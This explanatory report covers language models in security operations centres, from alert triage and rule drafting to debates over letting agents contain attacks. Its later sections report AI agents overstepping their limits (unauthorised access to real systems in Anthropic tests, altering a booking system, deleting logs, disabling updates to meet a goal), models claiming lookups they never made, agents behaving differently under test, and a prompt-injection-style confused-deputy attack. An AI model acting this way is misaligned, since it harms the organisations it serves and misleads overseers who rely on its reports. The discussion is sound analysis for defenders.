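# Language models in cybersecurity operations: detection, triage and the authority to act

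## How a security operations centre works

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Software records what happens on those systems, detection rules pick out activity that could be an attack, and analysts decide which of the resulting alerts need attention. Language models have recently come into use at every stage. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of 444 practitioners, found that 79% use AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% have made them a defined part of their workflow. Some products let the model close alerts, cut machines off from the network or disable accounts without human approval. Practitioners disagree about how much of this a model should do alone. Much of the disagreement depends on details of the work that are easiest to see in a real attack.

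### From log entry to alert

At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker got into a database server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility at the University of Illinois. One of the database's usernames had no password. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reconstructs the attack from the centre's incident report and alert records.

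Computers constantly write logs. Each entry is a line of text with a timestamp and a few facts. An entry for a network connection usually gives the two addresses, the port (a number identifying the service on the receiving machine), the protocol and the amount of data transferred. Intrusions and ordinary work often produce similar entries. No alert fired when the attacker connected, presumably because a login with a valid username is not suspicious in itself, especially on a research network with users all over the world.

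Then, at 03:44, the server contacted 250 outside machines on the same port within five seconds. This triggered the first alert because it matched a detection rule, a pattern that software compares with incoming log entries. Such a rule describes specific activity, while anomaly detectors flag departures from normal activity, and their alerts tend to give an analyst less information. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) point out in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* that a specific rule can identify the vulnerability under attack, while an anomaly detector may report only that traffic to some machine has risen.

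Most centres gather their logs and alerts in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which runs detection rules over them and lets analysts search them. The system misses events in any logs it doesn't receive. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that forwards logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers, the machines that manage user accounts, so events on the other two never appear in the SIEM. Logs also need converting to a common format, because products use different names for the same field, such as "src_ip" and "sourceAddress".

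The Illinois alerts came from a network monitor, which covers traffic between machines and very little of what happens inside them. Yang and colleagues looked at eleven successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, and the network monitor played no part in discovering four of them. Account owners noticed two of those four, and other people or tools found the other two. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software covers activity inside machines. It runs on each laptop or server, records when programs start and files change, and can usually isolate the machine on command. In Crowley's survey, endpoint alerts are the most common trigger for a response (86% of respondents), ahead of automated SIEM alerts (78%) and reports from users (77%).

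### Triage, escalation and containment

Each alert enters a queue for triage, where an analyst either closes it as harmless or escalates it for fuller investigation. Tier-1 analysts, usually the most junior, do most of the triage. Tier-2 analysts investigate the alerts they escalate, and tier-3 analysts do forensics and search for attackers that no detection rule has caught.

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, describe tier-1 work from the inside, having taken entry-level posts in a university SOC. One of their tickets reported that a device on campus had contacted a domain with links to malware. Resolving it took five lookups in five systems (a language model ran this one, by much the route an analyst would take):

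1. Find the traffic itself in the network logs.
2. Check the domain on VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many security scanners. Seventeen of 95 flagged the domain; none flagged its numerical address.
3. Search a different log system for the internal address behind the university's public one.
4. Match that internal address to a particular device.
5. Look up the device's owner in the staff and student directory.

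This work is slow, though none of it is hard. The researchers timed themselves on eight tickets and needed between 9 and 18 minutes each by hand. The shortest times understate how long manual work takes, because the researchers had already worked four of the tickets with the model's help. They averaged about 16 minutes on the four they had not seen before. The sample is tiny and the researchers built the competing tool, but the times give the right sense of scale.

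Containment means stopping an attack from spreading, and analysts often have to do it quickly and on partial evidence. In Illinois, an analyst recognised the incident at 07:11 and blocked all traffic to and from the database server. By then the server had been scanning and guessing passwords for almost three and a half hours and had set off 1,100 alerts. Outside vendors did not confirm that one of the downloaded files was malicious until about 08:10. The centre closed outside access to the database service on certain other servers that evening, and investigators did not have a snapshot of the compromised machine to examine until 23 December.

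### Why most alerts are harmless

Between December 2020 and July 2022 the same network monitor raised 14.4 million alerts. Yang and colleagues could tie 1,114 of them, about 0.01%, to successful attacks, and 1,101 of those involved the database server and its attacker. Another 27% were failed attempts, nearly all of them scanning. At least 49% were *benign triggers*, meaning that the rule matched what it was written to detect but the activity had a legitimate reason. Security testers under contract to the centre set off 2.7 million alerts this way. Nobody could confidently explain the remaining 24%.

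Some false alarms occur because a detection pattern is too broad. Banstola and colleagues encountered an alert for an attempted database attack using a "REVERSE" function, triggered by a request for an image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name. A better pattern would fix that. With a benign trigger, the pattern correctly matches activity that turns out to be legitimate, such as an authorised security test, so the analyst needs local knowledge, such as who hired the testers and when. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic report that the practitioners they studied blamed benign triggers for most of their false positives.

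Alert volumes are still high. For *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) recorded the alerts from a single detection tool on 44 of a company's servers. The tool produced 15,060 alerts in under six days, including 1,866 from an attack the researchers had staged. The company runs several such tools.

No team reads all of its alerts. In a Ponemon Institute survey reported in TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), the average organisation investigated 37% of them. Crogl, which sells AI to address this problem, paid for the survey. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) treats it as rational for overloaded analysts to ignore classes of alert that harmless local activity explains. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation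 in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) lists cruder ways of coping, such as using rules to silence whole categories and skimming by severity label.

Skimming alerts by severity is an unreliable way to find the real ones. Uetz and colleagues ranked the alerts in eight datasets by severity and measured how often a randomly chosen true alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one. The average was 0.72, but on the company's servers it was 0.50, which is no better than chance.

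Besides fatigue, another problem is that staff are away outside working hours. More of the Illinois attacks began outside working hours than within them, while discoveries peaked between eight and ten in the morning.

### Measuring a triage tool

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts in a day, 10 of them from real attacks. A tool escalates 40 alerts, including 8 of those 10, and closes the rest. The other 32 it escalated are false positives, harmless activity flagged as an attack. The 2 real attacks it missed are false negatives.

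- **Precision** is the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks: 8/40 = 0.20.
- **Recall** is the share of real attacks that the tool escalates: 8/10 = 0.80.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.20 × 0.80 / (0.20 + 0.80) = 0.32.

Overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure here, because this tool handles 96.6% of the alerts correctly, while a tool that closed every alert would handle 99% correctly.

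Precision also depends heavily on how rare attacks are. The 32 false positives are about 3.2% of the 990 harmless alerts. If both error rates stayed the same but only one alert in 10,000 were real, as in Illinois, the tool would catch 80 of the 100 attacks in a million alerts and wrongly escalate about 32,300 harmless ones. Precision would fall from 20% to about 0.25%. Ndichu and colleagues count this base-rate problem among the main causes of alert fatigue. Precision and F1 measured on a test set rich in attacks may therefore be a poor guide to performance on a live queue.

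F1 also weights missed attacks and false positives equally, which no SOC would do. A false positive at triage takes perhaps 15 minutes of someone's time, while a missed attack can leave an intruder active inside the network.

### Automation before language models

Much of this work was automated well before language models arrived. One widespread method, risk-based alerting, scores alerts with hand-written rules and sends them to an analyst only when their combined score is high enough. For example, an analyst is alerted when three different rules fire on a machine within a day, but not after a single odd event. Uetz and colleagues combined five such scoring rules and averaged 0.92 on the measure where severity labels scored 0.72, with no training data and very little computation. However, their scoring also used alerts that arrived after the one being scored, which would not be available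 in live use. With earlier alerts only, the average dropped to 0.75.

Unlike scoring, which changes what analysts read, platforms for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) change the systems themselves by running *playbooks*. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, uses that word for written steps that people follow, but in a SOAR platform a playbook is a script. A script for stolen passwords might check where a suspicious login came from, revoke the account's credentials if the address is on a blocklist, and otherwise open a ticket. The script can take only the branches that somebody wrote into it, so it is predictable but doesn't help in cases nobody foresaw. A language model that picks its own next step looks attractive for those cases.

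The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR platform, which runs response scripts automatically, may mistake normal behaviour for an incident, isolate the system and disrupt the service. It considers these platforms usually unsuitable for organisations without an established SIEM and an experienced team.

The Illinois centre had its own version, a "black hole router" that automatically blocks addresses when they match high-confidence rules. It handled 6.5 million alerts in those twenty months, 44.9% of the total, with no analyst involved. During the database attack, it blocked the intruder's scan of internal machines at around four in the morning, but the hijacked server kept scanning external machines until a person intervened at 07:11. The arguments for and against automatic containment therefore predate language models. Although the centre had chosen conservative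 rules for the router, nearly four in ten of the alerts it handled were benign triggers. What appeared to be the most persistent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the router.

### Levels of authority

Organisations already restrict which staff may act on an incident. NIST expects an incident response policy to state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and notes that leadership may reserve high-impact decisions, such as shutting down a critical service. Organisations also have to decide which of these actions a tool may take, whether a script or a language model runs it.

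| Level | What the tool does | What a mistake does |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise | Condenses the evidence behind an alert | An analyst starts from a wrong picture |
| Recommend | Proposes a verdict or a response | An analyst may accept bad advice |
| Close an alert | Marks the alert harmless | A real attack carries on, usually unnoticed |
| Take a reversible action | Ends a session, blocks an address | People lose access until staff undo it |
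| Take an irreversible action | Wipes a disk | Data may be gone for good |

The last two levels need *enforcement authority*, which is permission to change systems or accounts without a person approving each action. At these levels, it matters both whether an action can be reversed and how much stops working if it is wrong, which security teams call its *blast radius*. A reversible action can still have a large blast radius. For example, staff can unblock an address in seconds, but if it belonged to a payment system, the business cannot recover the hours of trade it lost.

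Closing an alert changes nothing on the network, but in practice it is a final decision. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) note in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review, so an attack behind it proceeds undetected. Nobody loses access when an alert is wrongly closed, so no complaint reveals the mistake, as one would after a wrongful block.

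An analyst who dismisses an alert also can't rely on the attack setting off another. The database server set off hundreds of alerts, so an analyst could have closed dozens of them and still traced the attack. In another of the Illinois cases, somebody used an internal account to mine Bitcoin on the centre's machines, and only one of the 24,921 alerts the network monitor raised that day was about the mining.

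## What language models do in detection, triage and reporting

Almost everything a SOC handles is text: log entries, detection rules, tickets, threat reports. Language models can read all of it and write most of it, so vendors and security teams have tried them at every stage. How much they add over older software varies widely by task.

### Drafting and tuning detection rules

A rule writer usually starts from a description of an attack, such as a vulnerability notice or a report on somebody else's intrusion. They turn it into a query in the SIEM's own language, or a rule in Sigma, an open format that software can convert for many SIEMs. Conversion tools existed before language models, but a person still had to read the report and work out what the attack would look like in the logs, and models can now draft that analysis.

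Amazon Web Services built a system for this because its engineers couldn't keep up. In 2025 the US vulnerability database published over 15 times more high-severity flaws than one internal team could write rules for, according to Garg, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *RuleForge*. The system takes a structured description of a flaw and writes five candidate rules for spotting web requests that exploit it. Each candidate gets up to five attempts at passing the automatic checks:

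1. The model invents ten test requests, seven malicious and three harmless, and the rule must sort at least eight correctly. It may fail two because the model sometimes mislabels its own tests.
2. A separate model call estimates how likely the rule is to miss attacks, and how likely it is to match something that merely tends to accompany them.
3. The rule runs against real web traffic. It has to match between 10 and 500 addresses, and threat intelligence must already list more than 70% of them as malicious. (Rules that inspect the body of a request skip this check.)
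4. A security engineer reviews whatever is left.

In a trial on fifty flaws, the second check cut the number of false-positive rules by 67% without losing any good ones. But when the researchers compared the model's criticisms of nine rules with those of experts, they found that it had missed limitations in three of the rules, so the engineer who does the final review still has to look for problems.

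Starting from a prose report is harder, because the model also has to find out which logs would show the attack. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 model configurations threat reports, logs from staged attacks, and tools to search both. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637 out of 1. Intermediate steps, such as finding the right report, counted for 35% of the marks, so the score is not the share of attacks detected. The model earned about 76% of the marks for those steps and 57% of the marks for the finished rule. The gap suggests that these models, from early 2026, were better at research than at writing the rule.

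Other systems narrow the task. The one in *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) starts from the most similar existing rules, and a second model checks the draft's syntax and meaning until it passes. *RulePilot* (2025) lets junior analysts describe a rule in plain language and also converts rules between SIEMs. Conversion can be difficult. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, tests models on 52 rules from a competitor's product, and 33 of them contain only a reference to a macro defined elsewhere, so a model can't translate them without the macro's definition.

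Once a rule is live, somebody has to tune it, mostly by adding exclusions, such as one that ignores a command when the backup program runs it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) points out that every exclusion narrows what the rule can detect, and that nobody records whether an attacker could deliberately meet the exclusion's conditions. Only 33% of the file-path exclusions in the rules it examined named protected system locations, where an attacker would need special privileges to write. A model can draft an exclusion in seconds, which makes it easier to add one without checking whether an attacker could use it.

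### Ranking alerts

Ranking determines what analysts look at first. Unlike triage, it gives no verdict on whether an attack is real, so a real attack with little impact may rightly rank below something uncertain but serious.

One of the largest ranking systems in use doesn't involve a language model. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes how Microsoft Defender, a security platform, ranks *incidents*, which are groups of related alerts. The software breaks each incident into components, such as a particular detector, an attack technique or an important machine, and adds up their scores. Rare components count for more, by the formula log((N + 1)/(n + 1)), where N is the number of past incidents and n is the number containing the component. A component found in 1% of incidents therefore weighs about 6.6 times as much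 as one found in half of them. Repeats of the same component add less and less, and experts can reduce the weight of components they know to be noisy.

Scores refresh with a median delay of five seconds. Because the score is a sum, the reasons an analyst sees are exactly the terms that produced it, whereas a language model's explanation is not guaranteed to reflect how it produced its output.

A language model could add the ability to interpret the meaning of log text, and this does help it detect attacks. In *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026), the two most accurate conventional classifiers found under a quarter of critical threats, while two language models found 85% and 96%. But the language models also flagged 45% and 78% of the harmless alerts, so a queue ordered by their results would be little better than an unsorted one.

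### Investigating an alert

Models differ most from earlier automation in how they investigate alerts. The model reads the alert, chooses a search, reads the result and decides whether to search again, until it gives a verdict. It queries the SIEM indirectly, by writing a request that names a tool and its settings. Ordinary software runs the query and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

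In an invented example, the endpoint software on laptop FIN-22 reports at 02:14 that PowerShell, the scripting tool built into Windows, ran an encoded command under the account of Ortiz, an accounts clerk. Attackers encode commands to hide them, but some legitimate management software also encodes its commands.

1. The model decodes the command, which downloads a file from an outside website and runs it. An IT department installing software might do the same, so the model searches for whatever started PowerShell.
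2. It was a scheduled task called "UpdateCheck", created at 01:58. If IT had set this up, other laptops should have the task as well. The model searches every machine for the name.
3. Only FIN-22 comes back. Either no other laptop has the task, or the others don't send this kind of log to the SIEM. The model checks, finds that 212 laptops sent task records that night, and rules out the second explanation.
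4. Next it looks up logins to Ortiz's account. One came at 01:51 from a foreign address that the account had never used before.
5. It checks the website on VirusTotal, where no scanner flags it. A site that the attacker set up last week would get the same result, so this counts for little.
6. The model stops searching and escalates. Its verdict cites the command, the task and the login, and adds that it could not establish whether Ortiz is travelling.

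If the model had found in the third step that IT's deployment account had created the task on all 212 laptops, the alert would have been a benign trigger and the model could have closed it after two searches.

A SOAR script could run every one of these lookups, but only if someone had anticipated the sequence, including the check on whether the other laptops were sending logs. Tsegai and colleagues identify this as the difference between language models and earlier tools, which process evidence by a fixed procedure and don't choose what else to gather when they don't have enough. The model also produces a written argument that an analyst can check and overrule.

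Some tools make a few lookups and answer in one pass instead of running the full loop. Others run several investigations and take the majority verdict, or have the model review its own verdict.

Logs are repetitive, and results pile up during long investigations. The agent in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) therefore splits each long analysis into segments, summarises the first and carries that summary into the next. Anything the model leaves out of the summary is missing from what it reads later.

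Models can also skip a step and write as if they had done it. Elastic tests models on a staged intrusion with working tools, and records every tool call because some models state a VirusTotal verdict without looking anything up. An analyst who reads only the verdict cannot tell whether the lookup took place. Elastic gives such an answer at most 6 out of 10, even if it is plausible.

### Summarising incidents and writing reports

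An analyst who takes over an incident needs to understand quickly what happened. Before language models, a tool could fill in a template or list the alerts in time order, but a person had to write the account.

The first job is deciding which alerts belong together. Elastic tests this with about 95 alerts from eight separate intrusions. Weaker models find only some of the eight, merge two into one, or split one into several. Merging is probably the worst of these errors, because the analyst may stop looking once the account seems complete.

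*SLS-Bench* (2026), a test of incident summaries, lists what a summary should contain: the main system affected, its normal behaviour, the trigger, how events progressed, the diagnosis and what remains uncertain. For the Illinois attack, that would include the login with no password and the scan two minutes later. It would also include the fact that for hours nobody had confirmed that the downloaded file was malicious, a detail that a fluent summary can easily leave out.

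How good a summary is depends heavily on what the model gets to read. Reviewing research on log summaries, *LLM4Log* (2026) finds that selecting the right logs is often the limiting factor, ahead of the model's ability to write. It also warns that common scores, which count the words a summary shares with a reference text, only partly reflect its usefulness in an incident. (Attackers write some of the text in those logs, which gives them a way to influence the summary.)

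Errors matter more in reports for managers, customers or regulators, who usually can't check the logs. *DeepFaith* (2026) cites work by Kramer and colleagues, who found that summaries written without human involvement often omitted key details and introduced factual errors, and that summaries were more reliable when people took part. *DeepFaith* concludes that a model is better suited to communicating findings than to reaching them alone. On that view, other software establishes the sequence of events and the model describes it.

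### Proposing a response

A language model can suggest how to respond to a confirmed or suspected attack, including one that no SOAR playbook covers, and can explain why it suggested those steps.

Elastic instructs its test agent to work in two phases. It must first confirm the threat by checking the file, searching the logs and reaching a verdict. It may then find out who is on call, open a case and create a chat channel for the responders. None of these steps acts on the attacked machine. Google Cloud's published design for a triage agent includes a step for human approval.

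Models can also write the playbook itself, but reading a playbook is a poor way to check it. Elastic creates and runs each workflow that a model writes, and finds that some look correct but fail when run.

### Why the model comes late

Language models can read logs, but no SOC sends them everything because the volume is too large. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulates a company of 200 people whose systems record 422,509 events a day. Detectors reduce these to 4,732 signals, and the model receives 85 alerts, or 0.02% of the original volume.

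Software combines signals into a running risk score for each person, machine or service, and raises an alert when the score crosses 0.7. A new signal of weight w changes the risk from r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), so two signals of weight 0.5 take an account from 0 to 0.75. Signals from rules that fire constantly get little weight, and the risk halves every six hours. The language model receives each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and some facts about the people and machines involved. It returns a verdict, a confidence level and a list of the events it relied on.

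Each call took between 0.9 and 6.1 seconds and cost between $0.0008 and $0.009, depending on the model. Multiplying these by the two volumes gives:

| | 85 alerts a day | All 422,509 events |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per day | $0.07 to $0.77 | $338 to $3,803 |
| Model time per day | 77 seconds to 9 minutes | 106 to 716 hours |

At the upper end, sending every event to the model would cost a 200-person company about $1.4 million a year and require about thirty simultaneous calls around the clock. All the detection software that runs before the model costs $0.0001 a day. At the same prices, a large cloud provider with a million events a second would pay between $69 million and $778 million a day.

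These totals are somewhat too high, because an event makes a shorter prompt than an alert. Sending events in batches of 25 would reduce the small company's bill to between $14 and $152 a day, which many firms could pay, so cost alone doesn't rule this out for a small organisation.

False alarms are the harder problem. If a model wrongly flagged one event in a thousand, it would produce over 400 false alerts a day, five times as many alerts as it now receives. It would also judge events one at a time, but in Canale's scenarios no single step of an attack is conclusive. The evidence comes from combining signals about the same account or machine, which simple arithmetic can do with little computation.

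Because the model runs late in the process, it never receives what the earlier stages discard. It can't investigate an attack that set off no detector, however well it reasons.

### Microsoft's triage agent

Microsoft sells an agent that triages alerts inside Defender. It began with phishing emails reported by staff, and as of May 2026 these were still the only alerts it handled outside preview. In preview, it also handled three kinds of identity alert and a longer list of cloud alerts. The identity alerts included password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts.

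The agent starts automatically when a supported alert appears. It assigns the alert to itself and tags the incident so that analysts can see what it is working on. For a reported email, Microsoft lists tools that analyse the text, open files and links in a safe environment, examine screenshots, consult threat intelligence and search other security data. The agent then classifies the email and records its reasons. If it concludes that the email is harmless, it marks the alert as a false positive and resolves it without asking anyone. If it finds an attack, it leaves the incident open for an analyst.

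It has permission to read security data, and emails where it needs them, but the only thing it can change is the alert. It cannot contain an attack by isolating a laptop or disabling an account. The decisions it makes without review are those that close an alert and end the investigation.

What the agent replaces varies by customer. Defender has a built-in rule that automatically resolves alerts about reported phishing. Customers have to turn the rule off to use the agent, which ignores resolved alerts. Where the rule had been on, nobody reviewed these alerts before the agent did.

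Analysts can correct the agent's verdicts on emails in plain language, and the agent turns approved corrections into lessons for similar cases. Microsoft advises analysts to be specific, for example by stating that mail from benefits providers must come from one named domain, rather than just writing "This email should be treated as phishing." This feedback is one way to supply the local knowledge needed to handle benign triggers, although it did not yet work for cloud or identity alerts. Microsoft itself reports that the agent improved accuracy and efficiency in controlled evaluations.

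### A multi-agent system in a 5G core

A system at a large telecom operator has much more authority. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*, written by the system's architect, describes how it protects the operator's 5G core, the central systems that connect phones and route their traffic. The system's five agents have separate jobs: triage, writing detection rules, proposing responses, fetching information about the network, and reviewing what the others propose.

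An anomaly detector scores incoming data, without using a language model, before any of it reaches the agents. Only unusual samples go through; the system reduces everything else to summary statistics and drops it. The architect learned to filter first from an early version that sent events to the agents too soon. The resulting cost and delay became apparent only under production load.

When the triage agent finds an unfamiliar pattern, it asks for two things at once: a rule that would have caught the pattern earlier, and a containment action in case it is malicious. Both proposals go to the reviewer, which submits them to a deterministic policy, meaning fixed rules in ordinary code. The system may then deploy a rule or contain a threat unasked, provided that the action is reversible, the equipment is not on a list of sensitive elements, and the proposal stays within limits. The architect's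 example policy sets these:

| Action | Most customer traffic it may put at risk | Lowest confidence allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy a detection rule | 0.5% | 0.7 |
| Contain a threat | 0.2% | 0.9 |
| Change a configuration | 0.3% | 0.8 |

Proposals below the confidence limit go to an analyst, with the agents' reasoning attached. According to the text, actions with too large a blast radius also go to an analyst, but the example code rejects them outright. The difference matters in a serious attack, when a large action may be the right one and someone needs to know it was proposed.

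The limits are fixed, but the agent that proposes an action estimates both the action's blast radius and its own confidence. An agent that underestimates the damage can therefore get a harmful action past a policy that works as written. In InfoQ's account, the reviewer has to validate configuration changes separately, which guards against this for those changes.

The architect reports that average detection and response times each fell by about 40%. The architect also reports that the agents generated more than eighty rules and that the human work per rule dropped from about three hours to fifteen minutes. People spot-check the rules. All these figures come from the operator's internal benchmark and incident records, with its previous system as the baseline.

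It is also unclear how much of the system was fully in service. Willem Berroubache, a security architect at the telecom company Orange, describes what appears to be the same platform in *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026), published by CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software. In June 2026 he called it "currently in active development with a rollout underway".

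## The case for models that only advise

Under an advise-only policy, the model may search logs, reach a verdict and propose a response, but a person must approve any action that could cause real damage if it were wrong. Hardly anyone wants people to approve every step, and a model that opens a ticket without approval does little harm. The policy would rule out the 5G system's automatic containment of threats.

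### The Five Eyes guidance

The main official statement of this view comes from six cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies include the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and two US bodies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA (2026) announced the document, ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, on 1 May 2026. It covers agents in general, and its worked examples involve purchasing, customer support and software updates, so applying it to a SOC takes some interpretation.

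The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Taken literally, this advice would rule out most SOC work, even work that makes no changes to systems, because a triage agent reads sensitive data such as security logs and staff email.

Some advocates of human oversight want a person to approve any action that is high-impact or where a mistake could do serious damage, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They want the people who design or run the system, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Under this approach, a request to delete logs has to wait until a person has reviewed it.

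The agencies also advise organisations to grade actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards to match. They recommend starting with well-defined, low-risk tasks, then giving the agent more access and independence in phases, and withdrawing both if it fails. Until standards and testing methods mature, they advise organisations to put reversibility and limiting risk ahead of efficiency.

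So the guidance is less strict than "only advise". The agencies would accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and they add a human approver when the stakes are high. They don't say whether isolating a laptop or disabling an account counts as moderate or high stakes.

### Privilege and the confused deputy

An agent needs powerful permissions to contain attacks. Nobody knows in advance which account an intruder will steal, so the agent needs permission to disable almost any account.

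The Five Eyes agencies illustrate the danger with the example of a purchasing agent. An organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts so that purchases go through smoothly, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and sends it carefully worded requests through that tool. The agent responds by changing contracts and approving payments, which an ordinary user could not do. The audit logs record this as a trusted agent's normal activity, which delays detection.

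In this pattern, which security engineers call a *confused deputy*, a program uses its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. The attacker in the example doesn't have to defeat the payment system's access controls, because they check whether the agent may approve payments, not who prompted it to.

A containment agent could become a confused deputy too. An intruder who cannot disable an administrator's account might trick the agent into doing it by making the administrator's activity look like an attack. This would lock out the person best placed to respond. If the agent could only advise, the intruder could still induce a bad recommendation but would then have to get it past an analyst.

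Narrower permissions also limit the damage an agent can do, and people who favour fixed limits rely on them heavily. But an agent allowed to isolate only ordinary laptops can still isolate the wrong one. An advisory agent carries privilege risk too, because it needs to read a great deal, and an attacker who gains control of it may be able to extract what it reads.

### Agents that exceed their task

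The agencies illustrate unexpected behaviour with an agent that installs security updates and can write anywhere in a device's file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch to every machine and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the insider isn't in the IT group authorised to ask. In a real intrusion, those logs might be the best record of what the attacker did.

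This is a slightly weak example of unpredictability, since the agent did what somebody told it to do. Tighter permissions, or a check on who was asking, would have stopped it. Another of the agencies' examples fits the argument better. In it, an agent assigned to keep a system running disables security updates, without being asked to, because they require restarts. The agent met its stated goal in a way that defeated the purpose behind it, which researchers call *specification gaming*.

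A minor case from August 2026 shows the same thing outside a test. ASD (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it.

More serious evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. Its checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe.

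The tests called for attacks, and the company had not enabled the safeguards that normally restrict such activity. It considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The models also kept to the goal they were given. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that a triage agent will start attacking outsiders, but better evidence that a capable model may continue a task when a sensible person would have stopped to check. In a SOC, an agent told to stop an intruder might isolate one machine after another on thin evidence. If each isolation needed approval, an analyst could stop the agent at the second machine.

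US agencies have begun to plan for AI agents that exceed their instructions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, offers voluntary guidance on such incidents, mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents.

### Who answers for a wrongful containment?

Suppose the agent had the power to act on the invented FIN-22 laptop alert described earlier. It detects the encoded command and the foreign login, and disables Ortiz's account. But Ortiz was travelling, and the command came from legitimate software. Payroll was due that morning, so disabling the account means two hundred people get their wages late.

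Somebody will want to know why an agent took an action, but the Five Eyes agencies warn that the reason can be hard to establish when one agent plans, another gathers information and another acts, and each leaves only a partial log. Running the agents again may not help, because the same prompt can lead to a different action the second time.

Official guidance is fairly clear about who is responsible inside the organisation. In its May guidance on AI in cyber defence, ASD (2026) says that accountability for outcomes should remain with the human cyber defender. In separate guidance on AI-enabled attacks, ASD tells organisations to name an executive accountable for the risks of their own AI use. The Five Eyes agencies add that each organisation's policies should define legal accountability for its AI agents.

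The guidance doesn't specify how a vendor and its customer should divide the cost of a wrongful containment, whether the analyst on duty is at fault, or whether outsiders who lost a service can claim compensation. ASD tells buyers to ask vendors who is accountable when the AI makes an error, which leaves the answer to negotiation. Neither the Five Eyes guidance nor ASD's May guidance cites a law that would settle these questions, and the Five Eyes document says it is not legal advice. Contracts and the ordinary law of negligence would presumably decide most disputes, with different results in different countries. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin warns that removing human oversight could create legal risks.

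Requiring approval at least means that an identifiable person saw the evidence and made a decision. Organisations have long run SOAR scripts that block addresses without anyone approving each block, and they remain responsible for the results. But approving a model in advance means less than approving a script, because a script's owner can read every branch before switching it on, and nobody can do that for a model that chooses its own next step.

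Requiring approval can also be unfair to the analyst. An analyst who has thirty seconds and a one-paragraph summary can't meaningfully take responsibility for disabling Ortiz's account. If approving an action makes the analyst accountable for it, the analyst needs enough time and evidence to be able to refuse.

### The difficulty of measuring the risk

A manager deciding whether an agent may disable accounts would want to know how often it will disable the wrong one. The Five Eyes agencies think current tests can't measure risks of this kind well. Results can change with small differences in wording and vary between scenarios, and the tests reproduce only some of the conditions of real use. The agencies conclude that these gaps make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent security reliably. They also warn that some agents behave differently during tests.

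Anthropic's experience supports the case for models that only advise. The company says that building tests that represent how a model will behave in deployment is an open research problem, even though it has far better access to its models than any customer does.

A tool's error rate in a SOC also depends on local facts, such as how often staff travel and which administrators run odd-looking scripts. A vendor's benchmark can't include these. ASD therefore tells organisations not to rely on vendor claims and demonstrations alone, but to test a tool in their own environment under realistic conditions, including noisy data, missing information and malicious activity.

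A team can estimate an agent's error rate through an advisory period, in which the agent proposes containment actions, analysts decide whether to take them, and the team records how often the proposals were right. Showing that the error rate is low takes many proposals. Suppose that 300 in a row are correct. An agent that was wrong 1% of the time would still produce such a run about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. The team could therefore be reasonably confident that the error rate was below 1%, but it would need about 3,000 correct proposals in a row to be as confident that the rate was below 0.1%. Many organisations won't make that many containment decisions in years, and the vendor may replace the model in the meantime.

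The calculation also assumes that the analysts judged the proposals correctly and that future cases will resemble past ones, but an attacker who studies the agent will try to create cases that differ.

This argument for caution weakens as tests improve. It also applies to advice, since a team that can't measure how often an agent's actions are wrong can't measure how often its recommendations are wrong either. But a person has a chance to catch a bad recommendation before it does harm.

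### Australia's advice on cyber defence

ASD has since applied these principles to security work. On 24 July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, ASD (2026) published a notice on the risks and benefits of agents. ASD called agents a potential "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders" and encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI.

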